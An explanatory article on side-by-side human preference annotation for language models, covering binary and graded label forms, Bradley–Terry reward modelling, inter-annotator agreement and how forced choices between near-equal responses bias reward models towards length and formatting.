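# Side-by-side annotation of language model outputs: binary choices, Likert scales and their weaknesses

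## What is side-by-side annotation, and what are the labels used for?

In side-by-side annotation, a person called an annotator reads two language model responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. Some annotators are contractors, some are programmers or scientists hired for their expertise, and some are ordinary users whose chatbot has just shown them two answers. Developers use the labels to train and rank language models.

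Side-by-side annotation needs people because much of what users want has no answer key. A computer can check a sum or run a program against tests, but it cannot check whether a story is engaging, which depends on things like creativity, pace and plot. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the story example in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which presents a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 human comparisons.

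### One comparison from start to finish

A user might give a language model the prompt "Write a short, friendly note asking my upstairs neighbour Marta not to play the piano after 10 pm." The model picks its words partly at random, so running the same model twice will produce two different notes.

Response A reads: "Hi Marta! I enjoy hearing you play, but the sound carries into my bedroom at night. Could you stop by ten? Thank you so much."

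Response B reads: "Hi Marta, would you mind not playing the piano after 10 pm? I get up early and the ceiling is thin. Thanks for understanding."

Both notes are adequate. A opens with a compliment, and B opens with the request. They are a near-equal pair, which means the two responses differ so little in quality that annotators have weak, unstable or no preferences between them. Not all pairs are this close. Wang and colleagues always took the two responses from different models, using a pool of 17 that varied widely in size. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and some of their pairs compared a model's summary with one by the post's author.

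Software then shuffles the positions so that neither model always appears on the left. Otherwise, an annotator's habit of favouring the first text would look like a preference for one model. Researchers can check for such habits afterwards by scoring wins for the first response as negative and wins for the second as positive, then averaging the scores. Wang and colleagues got an average of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. That rules out a strong overall lean to one side, though opposite habits in different annotators could still cancel out.

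Labelers also follow guidelines, which can change which response wins. With the piano notes, an instruction to reward warmth favours A, while an instruction to reward directness favours B. Stiennon and colleagues told their labelers to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the items near the top, but acknowledged that there were no firm rules for trading one off against another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. They had labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

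The simplest label is a binary choice, which records only which response the annotator prefers. If the form has no option to call the responses equal or to decline to judge, the task is a forced choice. Other forms offer a tie option or a graded answer. Wang and colleagues also asked annotators for a one- or two-sentence justification, and let them search the web but not use language models.

Say the annotator picks A and writes "warmer". The database stores the prompt, both texts, the label and the comment. The training data usually includes only the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. "Chosen" only means preferred to the other response. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that both responses may be wrong and one of them will still be the chosen one.

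Many projects collect only one label per pair, because a second label costs as much as labeling a new pair. Wang and colleagues collected three to five. They kept the three that agreed best, discarded the pair if those three still differed widely, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. Suppose the three labels on the piano notes are "A slightly better" twice and "B slightly better" once, or −1, −1 and +1. The average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. Pairs that round to 0 stay in the published dataset, but the team left them out when training on it.

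### Training a reward model

Training a language model requires feedback on far more responses than people can read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what annotators would choose. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Engineers typically start from an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score.

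Then the people drop out of the loop. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Both OpenAI teams subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability of that response under the current language model, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the model before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the language model from drifting into kinds of text that were not in the reward model's training data, for which its scores are unreliable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

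Ouyang and colleagues sped up the labeling by having people rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, which are far from independent because each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this.

### The Bradley–Terry model

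An annotator names a winner, while a reward model has to output a number. The usual bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability of preferring A at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives the modern version by writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

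P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single label this means reducing the loss

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Some values show how it behaves:

| Score gap r_A − r_B | P(A preferred) | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
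|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the responses their labelers wrote had an average score of zero.

The loss has no term for preference strength, which is how much better the annotator judged the chosen response to be. Each label widens the gap between the two scores, with a gradient of size 1 − σ(gap), the probability that the reward model had given to the other answer. If the two piano notes start with equal scores, the label "A" produces a gradient of size 0.5. A label on a pair in which one response is gibberish produces the same gradient if those two scores also start out equal.

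With a single label, the loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. Contradictory labels limit the gap. If 52 of 100 annotators choose A, the total loss is lowest at a gap of log(52/48), or 0.08, which is about right for a near-equal pair. So the reward model can learn from disagreement among annotators that a preference is weak. With one label per pair, it has to infer the disagreement from similar pairs, which only works if the dataset contains enough of them.

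### Comparing models by win rate

Labels can also rank finished models. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer one model's response to its opponent's. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model OpenAI built it from, 85% of the time (±3 points). The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the opponent and the prompts.

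Side-by-side annotation can also reward length rather than quality. Stiennon and colleagues compared their models' summaries with human-written ones from Reddit. Annotators preferred the summaries from a small model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, against 43% for a model several times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But the models trained on feedback had also learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the win rate by about 5 points, which still left the team's larger feedback-trained model at around 65%.

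Like the binary label, a win rate doesn't show how much better one response is than another. A model that is clearly better on a fifth of prompts and wins half of the rest by chance scores 60%, but a model with a small edge on every prompt can also score 60%. Companies still pay for these numbers. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of responses, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of launching a paid testing service.

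### From handwriting samples to chatbots

The method dates to 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone asked in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He noticed that the same person, shown the same two specimens on different occasions, gives different answers, and he based his measurements on this inconsistency. If the perceived quality of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value, then the proportion of times one specimen beats another can be used to calculate how far apart their typical values are. In his simplest case, a specimen that wins 84% of the time is about 1.4 units above its rival, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single specimen's perceived quality. Thurstone used the bell curve for the fluctuations. Replacing it with the logistic function gives the Bradley–Terry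 model.

Two of Thurstone's caveats apply directly to the piano notes. First, the law covers judgments in which "equal" is not an allowed answer, and it assumes that people report even the smallest difference they perceive in the right direction, which Thurstone thought was "probably not absolutely correct". Second, pooling a group's judgments is safe only if prejudices for or against particular features do not split the group. Thurstone also assumed enough repeated judgments to calculate a proportion for each pair, which someone with only one label per pair cannot do.

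Reinforcement learning researchers were using human ratings and rankings by the early 2010s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and clicked on the better clip. About 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The team fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing the worse clip normally shrinks towards zero as the gap in quality grows. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, the team assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better clip at 95%.

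*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, including summarizing Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues followed a year later, and InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions.

### Why compare instead of scoring?

The usual reason given for asking people to compare outputs is that they are better at comparing than at scoring, even though a score from 1 to 10 seems simpler to ask for and carries more information. Christiano and colleagues wrote that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, but they reported this as their experience and did not test it on human raters. Their experiment on comparisons and scores used computer-generated feedback, so it is evidence about how well a reward model trains, not about how consistently people judge.

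Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) provide better evidence in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*. They ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task, and randomly assigned each person to give either numbers or comparisons. To compare the two fairly, they converted the numbers into comparisons afterwards. Direct comparisons had the lower error in all seven tasks and took less time. For distances between cities, the error was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted numbers. Counting spelling mistakes took a median of 525 seconds, while choosing the paragraph with more mistakes took 144.

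The claim is weaker for text quality than these figures suggest. Of the seven tasks, rating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance is the most like judging chatbot responses, and it showed the smallest advantage, with error rates of 29% against 31%. That task had no correct answers, so "error" meant disagreement between people. Each comparison also gives only one bit of information, so Shah and colleagues recommended comparisons only where they are sufficiently less noisy than scores, and advised running a small trial first. Older survey research is also mixed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites a 1985 study in which ranking and rating captured overall preferences about equally well, and a 2000 study in which forced-choice ranking separated the items more clearly.

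People often confuse this argument with another, that judging an answer is easier than writing a good one. The second argument is a reason to collect judgments instead of having annotators write example answers, but it does not favour comparisons over scores, because both are judgments.

### What "Likert scale" means

Papers on language models use the term "Likert scale" for almost any graded answer, but the method that the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932 is narrower. A respondent says how strongly they agree or disagree with each of several statements, and the researcher adds up the answers. The scale is the sum of these answers, and a single question with five possible answers is called an item.

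The looser usage of "Likert" is a problem because it covers two different tasks. A pointwise rating scores one response on its own, even if another response is on the screen. On a comparative Likert scale, which runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", the annotator gives a single answer about the pair. Ouyang and colleagues use "Likert" for a pointwise rating of overall quality from 1 to 7. Lambert uses it for the comparative kind. Stiennon and colleagues use it for both 7-point ratings of single summaries and a 9-point scale on which labelers said how confident they were that one summary beat the other. Confidence is different from the size of the preference, since a person can be sure of a small difference.

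The two tasks preserve different information. An annotator might give both piano notes 4 out of 5, which shows that both are good but not which one the annotator prefers. On a comparative scale, the same annotator might answer "A is slightly better", which shows the preference but could equally describe two terrible notes.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same label to the same item. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and researchers 73%. The researchers' agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, and rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

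Two people who flip coins would agree on half of all binary choices, so raw percentages flatter the annotators. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each person kept their overall proportions of answers but assigned them at random. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs. Both choose A on 40 and both choose B on 30, so p_o is 0.70. The first chose A 50 times in total and the second 60 times, so p_e is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. Kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, where 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. With shuffled positions p_e stays close to one half, and an agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

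For graded labels, weighted kappa penalizes disagreements by the square of their distance. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, which isn't directly comparable to the 0.45 because it measures something different. They credit part of the high value to filtering out the outlying labels and the pairs with large disagreements, but the squaring also matters. If we take the labels at face value, "A much better" and "B much better" are 6 apart, which gives a penalty of 36, while "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are 2 apart, which gives a penalty of 4. Annotators can therefore disagree about the winner of many near-equal pairs and still reach a high weighted kappa.

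It is also hard to tell from agreement rates why people differ. If half of all annotators always choose the warm note to Marta and the other half always choose the direct one, two random annotators will agree half the time. They will also agree half the time if everyone is guessing. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to show the same people the same pair again and measure their test–retest consistency, which is how often a person repeats their earlier label.

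## What response options do annotators get?

Annotation forms range from two buttons to nine-point scales. Lambert calls designing these interfaces more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes to a form affect the answers.

### The forms in use

In a binary choice, annotators pick one of two outputs. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes a task of this kind on Mechanical Turk, where workers earned one cent per comparison and the majority vote of three workers decided each pair. Annotators may also get a tie option, as in *TaP* (2025), which used people's choices on 300 prompts to check labels produced by language models.

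Some projects split the tie option in two. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, compared a multilingual model with its rivals and let annotators answer "Both good" or "Both bad". *Which Prompts Make The Difference* (2023) gave annotators the same two options but counted both as ties in the analysis. The form in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has "Tie" and "Both Fail".

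On comparative Likert scales, annotators also rate the strength of their preference. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), they picked a winner and then chose one of four grades for how much better it was. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) kept four grades but reworded the lowest. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback cheaply, has only two. Five-point scales with a tie in the middle appear in Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a scale of preference strength, which Lambert counts as having eight points.

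| Form | Options | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | "Answer A is more aligned", "Answer B is more aligned" | *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* |
| Choice with a tie | "Response A Win", "Response B Win", "Tie" | *TaP* |
| Choice with two kinds of tie | Either response, "Both good", "Both bad"; also "Incomprehensible prompt" | Üstün and colleagues |
| Two strengths, no tie | "better" or "slightly better", for either response | *AlpacaFarm* |
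| Four strengths, no separate tie | "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", "negligibly better / unsure" | *Llama 2* |
| Four strengths, no separate tie | As above, but the lowest is "marginally better" | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Five points | "much better" or "slightly better" for either response, or "Tie" | Cohere |
| Five points | The same strengths, with "about the same" in the middle | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
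| Three strengths, no tie, plus a way out | "much better", "better" or "slightly better" for either response, or "Neither response is valid" | *HelpSteer2-Preference*; Wang and colleagues |
| Eight points | Preference strength in either direction, no middle | Anthropic, as counted by Lambert |
| Nine points | Confidence that one summary is better than the other | Stiennon and colleagues |

### The piano notes on four forms

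Suppose an annotator likes both notes to Marta and leans slightly towards A because it is warmer.

On a binary form, the label is "A". It would be the same if B had insulted Marta, or if both notes had insulted her and A's insult had been milder.

On the Aya form, an annotator who leans slightly towards A has to decide whether that counts as a preference. They can click A to record the lean or "Both good" to record that both notes are fine, but they can't do both. Üstün and colleagues told annotators to use ties sparingly, which favours choosing A. Of the four forms, only this one would let an annotator mark two insulting notes as failures.

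On the Llama 2 form, the annotator chooses A and then "negligibly better / unsure". That label covers both an annotator who is certain that the notes are almost equally good and one who has no idea how Marta takes compliments, and so might be missing a large difference.

On the nine-point form, the annotator reports confidence. If 1 means certainty that A is better and 9 means certainty that B is, this annotator might choose 4. A colleague who thinks a compliment always helps, but only a little, might choose 1. Their labels are far apart even though they agree that the difference is small.

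None of these answers mentions warmth. To learn the reason, the developer needs a comment box or a further question.

### An odd or even number of points

A scale with an odd number of points has a middle, which annotators can use to rate the responses as equal. A scale with an even number has no middle, so annotators must pick a winner. *HelpSteer2-Preference* leaves out the middle to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder at differences, including ones that seem minor. This works if there is a difference to find, but annotators have to pick a winner even when there isn't one.

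The number of options on a form can differ from the number of points on its preference scale. The HelpSteer form has seven options, but only six form a scale, with three strengths of preference in each direction. The seventh is "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that looking for a winner is pointless. Llama 2's four grades, combined with the choice of winner, make eight positions, the same number that Lambert counts on Anthropic's scale.

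An even scale can also have an option that works like a tie. Some pairs in *AlpacaFarm* differed only in punctuation. The team told annotators to call one response "slightly better" in such cases, but to use the "slightly better" options as little as possible overall. About 18% of the preferences were "slightly better", and the team counted them like any other win. Anthropic's team discarded comparisons where the worker chose the weakest grade, so choosing it had the same effect on the dataset as declining to answer.

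A form can include a tie option and still force a choice between two good responses. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how human and model judges rate answers in several languages, annotators could choose either response or "Both are equal". But the instructions allowed this last option only when the annotator could not analyse the responses or when both were garbage. If both were good, the annotator had to choose the better one. Anyone comparing tie rates across projects therefore needs the instructions as well as the scale.

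### Words or numbers

Comparative scales usually describe their options in words, while scales for rating single responses often do so at only a few points. On the InstructGPT form, Ouyang and colleagues labeled 1 as worst and 7 as best. Stiennon and colleagues also used a seven-point scale when they had summaries rated separately, but they described 1, 4 and 7. For accuracy, 1 meant that the summary was completely wrong, 4 that it had at least one substantial claim that was missing from the post or contradicted it, and 7 that it had no incorrect or misleading statements. They then added a rule that any unsupported claim, however small, capped the score at 5. This made it unclear when to give a 6, and the instructions referred confused labelers to a list of frequently asked questions.

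A slider can hide its numbers from annotators. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares judgments of written and spoken responses, participants rated each response on a slider from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect") without seeing the value. The team hid it to avoid anchoring, in which a number that people have seen shifts their later answers towards it. They copied this design from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset. At the end, participants also made binary choices with a tie option.

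When annotators see only words, developers usually convert the answers to numbers. The HelpSteer teams coded their six options as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. When they average these codes, "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", although nobody asked the annotators whether the difference was three times as large. Because the scale has no zero, the two "slightly better" options are 2 apart, while all other neighbouring options are 1 apart.

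Different groups of annotators may also use the same words differently. Wang and colleagues hired one vendor, Scale AI, for general, science and coding prompts, and another, Translated, for multilingual prompts. Scale AI's ratings had peaks near "better" in both directions, while Translated's clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would leave smaller differences between the responses. Since the vendors labeled different prompts, the data can't separate the two explanations.

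Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for such differences by setting a confidence threshold for each labeler, above which they expected the labeler's choices to agree with the researchers' 80% of the time. When comparing reward models, they used only validation labels above these thresholds, so a rating of 3 could count from one labeler but not from another.

### One overall judgment or several criteria

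When annotators answer a single overall question, they have to weigh the criteria themselves. Anthropic's team asked crowdworkers to choose the more "helpful and honest" response and largely let them decide what helpful meant, though it did tell them that lying isn't helpful. The team didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with broken web links. The label doesn't show whether a worker missed the broken link or noticed it and preferred the response anyway.

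One remedy is to collect separate comparisons for each criterion. Meta did this for helpfulness and safety in *Llama 2*, so that each could have its own guidelines. Anthropic also ran two tasks. In the second, called red teaming, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the *more harmful* of the two. Their choice determined how the conversation continued, so it tended to get worse as it went on. The team came to believe that this had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others mostly have workers choose the response that moves the conversation in the better direction.

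Another remedy is to tell annotators how to weigh the criteria. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* gave Mechanical Turk workers a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071), which weights helpfulness and verbosity equally, and asked which answer was more aligned with it. This makes the standard explicit, but it is unclear how workers paid one cent per comparison used such precise numbers.

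Developers can also ask for scores on each criterion before the overall choice. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then gave their preference. The scores show where the responses differ, but they add ten judgments per pair.

Asking annotators for a reason takes less work. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) took 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, asked three people per pair which response was more helpful, and tracked their mouse movements as they read. Each person then chose a reason from "More Helpful", "More Accurate", "More Concise", "Less Harmful" and "Other", though "More Helpful" mostly repeats the question. Open answers can give more detail but take longer. In *PARIKSHA*, annotators had to record 20 to 35 seconds of speech explaining why they chose one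 response and rejected the other.

### Single pairs or rankings

InstructGPT's labelers ranked several outputs at once and also answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained violent content.

Ranking forces an annotator to be consistent. If an annotator instead judges each pair of three responses separately, without ties, there are eight possible sets of labels. Two of them are circular, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Ranking prevents this and produces tidier data, but a circular result can be a useful sign that the responses are close or that the annotator is switching between criteria.

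A ranking also shows only the order of the responses, not the distances between them. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a user study in which each participant used one of six interfaces. Two of the ranking interfaces spaced the options automatically, so participants could not use a wide gap to signal a strong preference. One required a strict order and the other allowed indifference. The remaining interfaces included a pair of buttons and a slider. Participants worked on either text summaries or the colours of images.

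Some rankings include an edited response. Part of the Llama 3 preference data has three ranked responses per prompt, with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

Comparing one pair at a time suits conversations. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote a message, chose between two replies, and continued from the one they chose, making about four comparisons per conversation. Each comparison therefore has a different conversation history, shaped partly by the worker's earlier choices.

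### The Command A protocol

Cohere combined separate scores with a graded comparison when it tested Command A against other companies' models in 2025. It used about 800 prompts: 350 general, 150 on reasoning and 300 on code. Annotators wrote most of them, because competitors' models might have been trained on existing prompts. Cohere preferred a fixed set to Arena-style voting, where a new model often needs several thousand votes for a reliable score and users tend to ask about simpler topics.

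For each prompt, the annotator sees two responses in random order and goes through three steps:

1. Score each response separately from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect).
2. Mark common failure modes, if desired.
3. Compare the two responses on the five-point scale, from "Completion A is much better" to "Completion B is much better", with "Tie" in the middle.

On average, 65 annotators contribute to a run of 800 samples. That is about 12 samples each if every sample gets one label.

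Cohere then calculates

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

"Much better" and "slightly better" each count as one win. Suppose a model has 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses. Its win rate is 50%, even if every win was "slightly better" and every loss was "much worse". One way to use all five points is to score the answers as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The same model would then score (40 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.5 + 40 × 0) / 100, or 40%.

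Cohere found that computing the win rate over all five points did not change the ranking of models. It kept the scale because, it says, the finer options help annotators gain confidence in their ratings. It gives no figures for either claim. The first is easy to believe for models that are far apart. On reasoning prompts, Command A's win rates against five opponents ran from 30.7% to 71.7%, and the choice of weights would rarely reorder models with gaps that large. The claim is less certain for models that are close. Command A's win rate against GPT-4o on general prompts was 50.4%, and with 350 prompts and one label each, chance alone could move such a figure by about 5 points either way. Annotators who feel more confident may work more willingly, but they are not necessarily more accurate.

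To collect training data for instruction following, Cohere had annotators rate two responses separately (pointwise) instead of comparing them directly. Cohere turned the two original responses into a preference pair only if their ratings differed. If the better response was still short of the top rating, the annotator also rewrote it.

### What developers disclose

Cohere and NVIDIA published the exact wording of their options in 2025. Research teams still publish theirs, and the forms with "Both Fail" and "about the same" appeared in papers from September and October 2026.

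Much less is public about how companies collect preference data for their main products. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, but Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of their kind. The lack of open data may be partly due to vendors' default terms, which often forbid buyers from publishing the data.

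Some forms are visible to anyone who uses the products. Lambert reproduces a screen from an earlier version of ChatGPT with two almost identical answers side by side, and one from an early version of Arena with a tie option. Screenshots don't show whether a company uses the votes to train its next model, only to compare existing ones, or for something else. They also go out of date, as do the published Anthropic and Meta forms, which date from 2022 to 2024 and are weak evidence of what either company uses now.

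## What goes wrong when annotators must choose between nearly equal responses?

In a forced choice, an annotator who has no preference between two responses must still pick one. They might pick at random or based on something irrelevant, such as which response is longer or which one they read last. Either way, the stored label is identical to one from an annotator who was sure.

Close pairs make up a large part of some datasets. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose scale has no tie option, the averaged label was zero for 22% of the pairs and "slightly better" for another 33%. Choices may be especially hard to predict when strong models answer people who don't know the subject. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers asked popular models about topics that the workers had probably heard of but did not know well. Reward models given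 only the text predicted about 55% of the choices in 695 side-by-side comparisons, barely better than guessing, regardless of their size. A larger dataset might have revealed patterns that these models missed.

Written justifications don't reliably reveal a weak preference either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then explain each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining that the "morning star" is Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. Explanations of swapped choices were about as long as explanations of real ones and took about as long to write.

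A fluent comment is therefore weak evidence of a firm choice. The participants may still have had a preference to begin with, since they could no longer see the two responses side by side and some may have trusted the page over their own memory.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* found that annotators who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree with each other. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for those who agreed. A dataset that records only the final choice loses these signs of hesitation.

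### Random answers and shared habits

How much harm a forced answer does depends on how annotators break the tie. If they do it at random, the errors tend to cancel out. Say that people with a real opinion choose A with probability p, and that a fraction f of all answers are coin flips. The share of labels for A is then

(1 − f)p + f/2

If 30% of answers are coin flips (f = 0.3) and 80% of the rest favour A (p = 0.8), A's share falls from 80% to 71%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90, which is too small but still favours A. Coin flips shrink the gap without reversing it. If every answer is a coin flip, the gap is zero, which is correct for two equally good responses.

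Random choices take many labels to cancel out, though, and many projects collect only one per pair. A single label puts no limit on the score gap, so a large enough reward model can memorise a random choice, using whatever happens to distinguish the two texts. If the annotator randomly picked the note that begins "Hi Marta!", the model might learn to score the exclamation mark higher. Other pairs will correct this only if there are enough of them and training stops before the model has memorised those too.

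Wu tested how random errors affect reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of Anthropic's preference data. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap was more sensitive, halving when Wu swapped 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Since a coin flip gives the wrong answer half the time, those swap rates correspond to coin flips on about 33% and 65% of pairs. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss this much noise.

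When Wu made the labels random by swapping half of them, which removes all information about preferences, the reward model's scores followed response length more closely than those of a model trained on the original labels. So a reward model can learn to favor longer responses even if the annotators' guesses were unrelated to length.

In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to reverse based on score gaps. Reversing labels on the pairs with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact, while reversing those on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Reversing labels is harsher than guessing, which would leave half of them unchanged. Still, the result suggests that labels on close pairs matter.

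More data doesn't correct the bias from systematic tie-breaking. If annotators with no preference choose the longer response 60% of the time, the best-fitting score gap is log(60/40), or 0.41, in favour of the longer response, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley–Terry training recovers the preference probabilities in the data, provided that some set of scores can represent them and the model is flexible enough. The proof also applies when those probabilities come from a tie-breaking habit, such as choosing the longer response.

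Annotators may have used length only to choose between nearly equal responses, but reinforcement learning then gives the language model a higher score for longer text on every kind of prompt, including those where an annotator would have found the extra text annoying.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) show how a bias in the labels can grow. They examined 2,500 response pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response used list-style formatting, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was only 54.4%.

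The team then used a language model to rewrite responses so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36). For jargon, the reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, even though the labels had favoured jargon by less than 5 points.

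The case is less clear for lists, because the reward models and the human judges mostly agreed on them, and some answers are easier to read as a list. The training data also combines several datasets, and the team didn't separate near-equal pairs from the rest, so the preferences don't necessarily come from tie-breaking. The experiment is better evidence that reward models exaggerate preferences in the labels than of how those preferences arose.

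### Which irrelevant features break ties?

Much of the research on these biases is about language models acting as judges. There is less evidence on people, and it differs a lot between position, length and opening words.

When options are nearly equal, their position can influence which one people choose. The best-known example is an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu recounts. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people described differences in quality that did not exist.

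Annotators of text seem less affected by the order of responses. The 300 people in *Tracing How Annotators Think* showed no significant lean towards the first or second response, and neither did the annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of its comparisons with the responses swapped, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), about 20% of the time people stuck with one position when the order changed, compared with about 25% for random choice.

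These figures mix easy pairs with hard ones, so they could hide a position bias that matters only when the responses are close. *HelpSteer2-Preference* shows a hint of one. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Most of that difference comes from the "slightly better" labels, where the second response led by 18.5% to 14.8% of all comparisons. Among stronger preferences, it led by only 23.1% to 21.7%.

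One would expect this pattern if annotators broke ties in favour of the response they read last. However, the team points out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators also gave the second response a higher helpfulness score more often, but this doesn't settle the question because they could see both responses when scoring.

Position is the easiest of these habits to neutralise, because software can shuffle the sides. If an annotator always clicks the left button when unsure, shuffling makes those choices random with respect to the responses. Reward models usually get no information about which side of the screen a response was on, so they can't learn the habit. Shuffling doesn't remove habits based on length or formatting, because these are part of the text.

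People chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing AI judges. The 2023 study of cognitive biases found almost no preference for longer responses, at 52%. Annotators for *Cheems* tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong.

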